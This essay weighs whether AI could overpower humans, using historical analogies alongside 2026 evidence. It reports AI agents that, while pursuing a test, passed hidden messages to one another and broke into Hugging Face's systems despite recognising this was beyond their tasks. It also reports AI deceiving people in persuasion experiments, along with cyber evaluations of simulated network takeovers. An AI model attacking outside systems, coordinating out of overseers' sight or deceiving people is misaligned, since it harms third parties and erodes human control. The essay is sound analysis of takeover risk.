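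### What would the AI want?

Isolated peoples survive largely because stronger states leave them alone. Similarly, humanity's survival so far is weak evidence of what AI could do, because nobody knows of a capable AI system that has tried to defeat humans.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had the much smaller aim of passing a test. Like the settlers who ate the moa, they did harm while pursuing something else. Their small aim also limited the harm, since most of what the company owned was of no use to them. With a larger aim, they could have used the same skills to do much more damage, so the incident does not show the most harm they could do.

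People can shape an AI's aims through training, an advantage that moa did not have over their hunters. But this advantage is unreliable. OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack another company, and METR found that agents joined in even though they recognised the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

### How long would it take?

By METR's account, the agents started their message board on 8 July and attacked on 11 July. Hugging Face shut them out two days later. Tenochtitlan took more than two years to fall, and the moa took about a century to die out. Speed favours the AI in any contest inside computers, but it helps much less where a plan has to wait for experiments or factories.

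Humans have had far more warning than any earlier weaker party. They have discussed the danger since Turing's day, and several organisations now measure dangerous AI abilities as they develop. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) applies METR's measure, the length of tasks AI can complete, to hacking, but requires an 80% success rate instead of 50%. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it estimated that the length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and two newer models then beat both trends.

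If the length of the tasks kept doubling every 4.7 months, they would be about 34 times as long in two years. A defence that takes two years to build would have to withstand attackers far more capable than those its designers had seen. AISI warns that the trend is not a prediction, and its longest tasks are already too easy to measure the best models properly.

People can act on a warning only if they recognise it. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) reports that OpenAI staff traced the origins of the July attack to 7 May, when the company was testing an unreleased model. Fortune also dates the break-in to 9 July, two days before METR's date for the attack. One of the investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the incident was "a major warning shot" and might be the last. The warning was unusually visible because the agents left tens of thousands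 of messages behind. More careful agents might have left much less evidence.

### Would it be harm, control or elimination?

AI systems can already do harm in computer networks. To measure how much, AISI built a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, from reconnaissance to full takeover. It would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first to finish the attack, in three of its ten attempts. The model completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

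By May a newer version of the same model had finished the first simulation in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second simulation, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system that no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts.

*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an earlier comparison of seven models, found that each tenfold increase in the computing power spent on an attempt improved performance by roughly the same amount, with no sign of levelling off. An attacker with a great many computers could therefore go further, but the cost would rise steeply, which gives some power to whoever owns the computers.

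These simulations leave out much of what makes a real network hard to attack. The testers told the model to attack and gave it access to the network. There were no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself, but says it can't be sure about well-defended ones. The July attack provides some of the missing evidence, since Hugging Face had defenders. The agents still got in and moved through several internal systems over a weekend, but they could not stay in once people responded.

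Evidence from biology is less alarming, though older. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) describes a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks of the kind needed to produce a virus. The researchers randomly gave some participants AI models and the internet, and the others only the internet. About 5% of the AI group completed the core series of tasks, compared with about 7% of the others, so the AI gave no significant gain.

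The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks. The best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from a modest reduction to more than a doubling. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. It also tested beginners using models from mid-2025, so it can't show how much the stronger models of 2026 would help a trained biologist. It does show that a model can contain a great deal of knowledge about biology without being able to teach someone to do an experiment, which supports Grace's suspicion that some knowledge is hard to get from text.

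Across these domains, AI has outperformed experts in short written conversations, taken over undefended networks and caused real but limited damage to a company. The agents briefly controlled some of Hugging Face's machines, but never its people. A decisive advantage would mean keeping control while governments, companies and rival AIs all tried to take it back. No one has tested whether an AI could do this, and in the one real attack the defenders won within days. That result applies only to the systems involved, none of which was superintelligent.

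### What would people understand?

Humans have a large advantage over animals here, because they can study an attack afterwards and explain it to one another. Security engineers already knew the kinds of attack the agents used on Hugging Face, but the investigators had some trouble following the agents' messages. They first took one recurring term for a stage in a project, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. More time and data cleared up that mistake, so they had lacked information rather than a concept. A few passages of the agents' reasoning stayed unclear to them.

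The people in the persuasion experiments understood less of what was happening to them. The researchers did not tell them whether they were talking to a person or a machine. Their sense that a partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). Anyone could have checked the claims with a search engine, but the messages arrived faster than most people would care to check them. This gives the AI an advantage that does not depend on ideas humans are unable to grasp.

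### Which similar cases ended differently?

AISI's figures include failures, which the usual lists of conquests leave out. But nobody knows how many other agents have tried something like the July incident and failed, or succeeded without anyone noticing.

In no earlier case did one party make, own and supply another that was far more intelligent than itself. Slave soldiers are the closest parallel on ownership, though they were no more intelligent than their masters. The sultans of Egypt built an army of Mamluks, bought as boys and trained for war. In 1250 the Mamluks killed the sultan and took power, which they held until 1517. The Ottoman sultans relied on a similar force, the janissaries, who killed Osman II in 1622 and resisted reform for generations but never replaced the dynasty. In 1826 Mahmud II destroyed them with artillery troops who had stayed loyal.

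Creating and paying for a force was therefore not enough to control it. Mahmud won because he had a second force that he could trust, just as Grace's defenders would need AI they could trust. He had also been on the throne for 18 years, during which the janissaries had not become better soldiers, whereas AI systems would keep improving while people prepared a defence against them.
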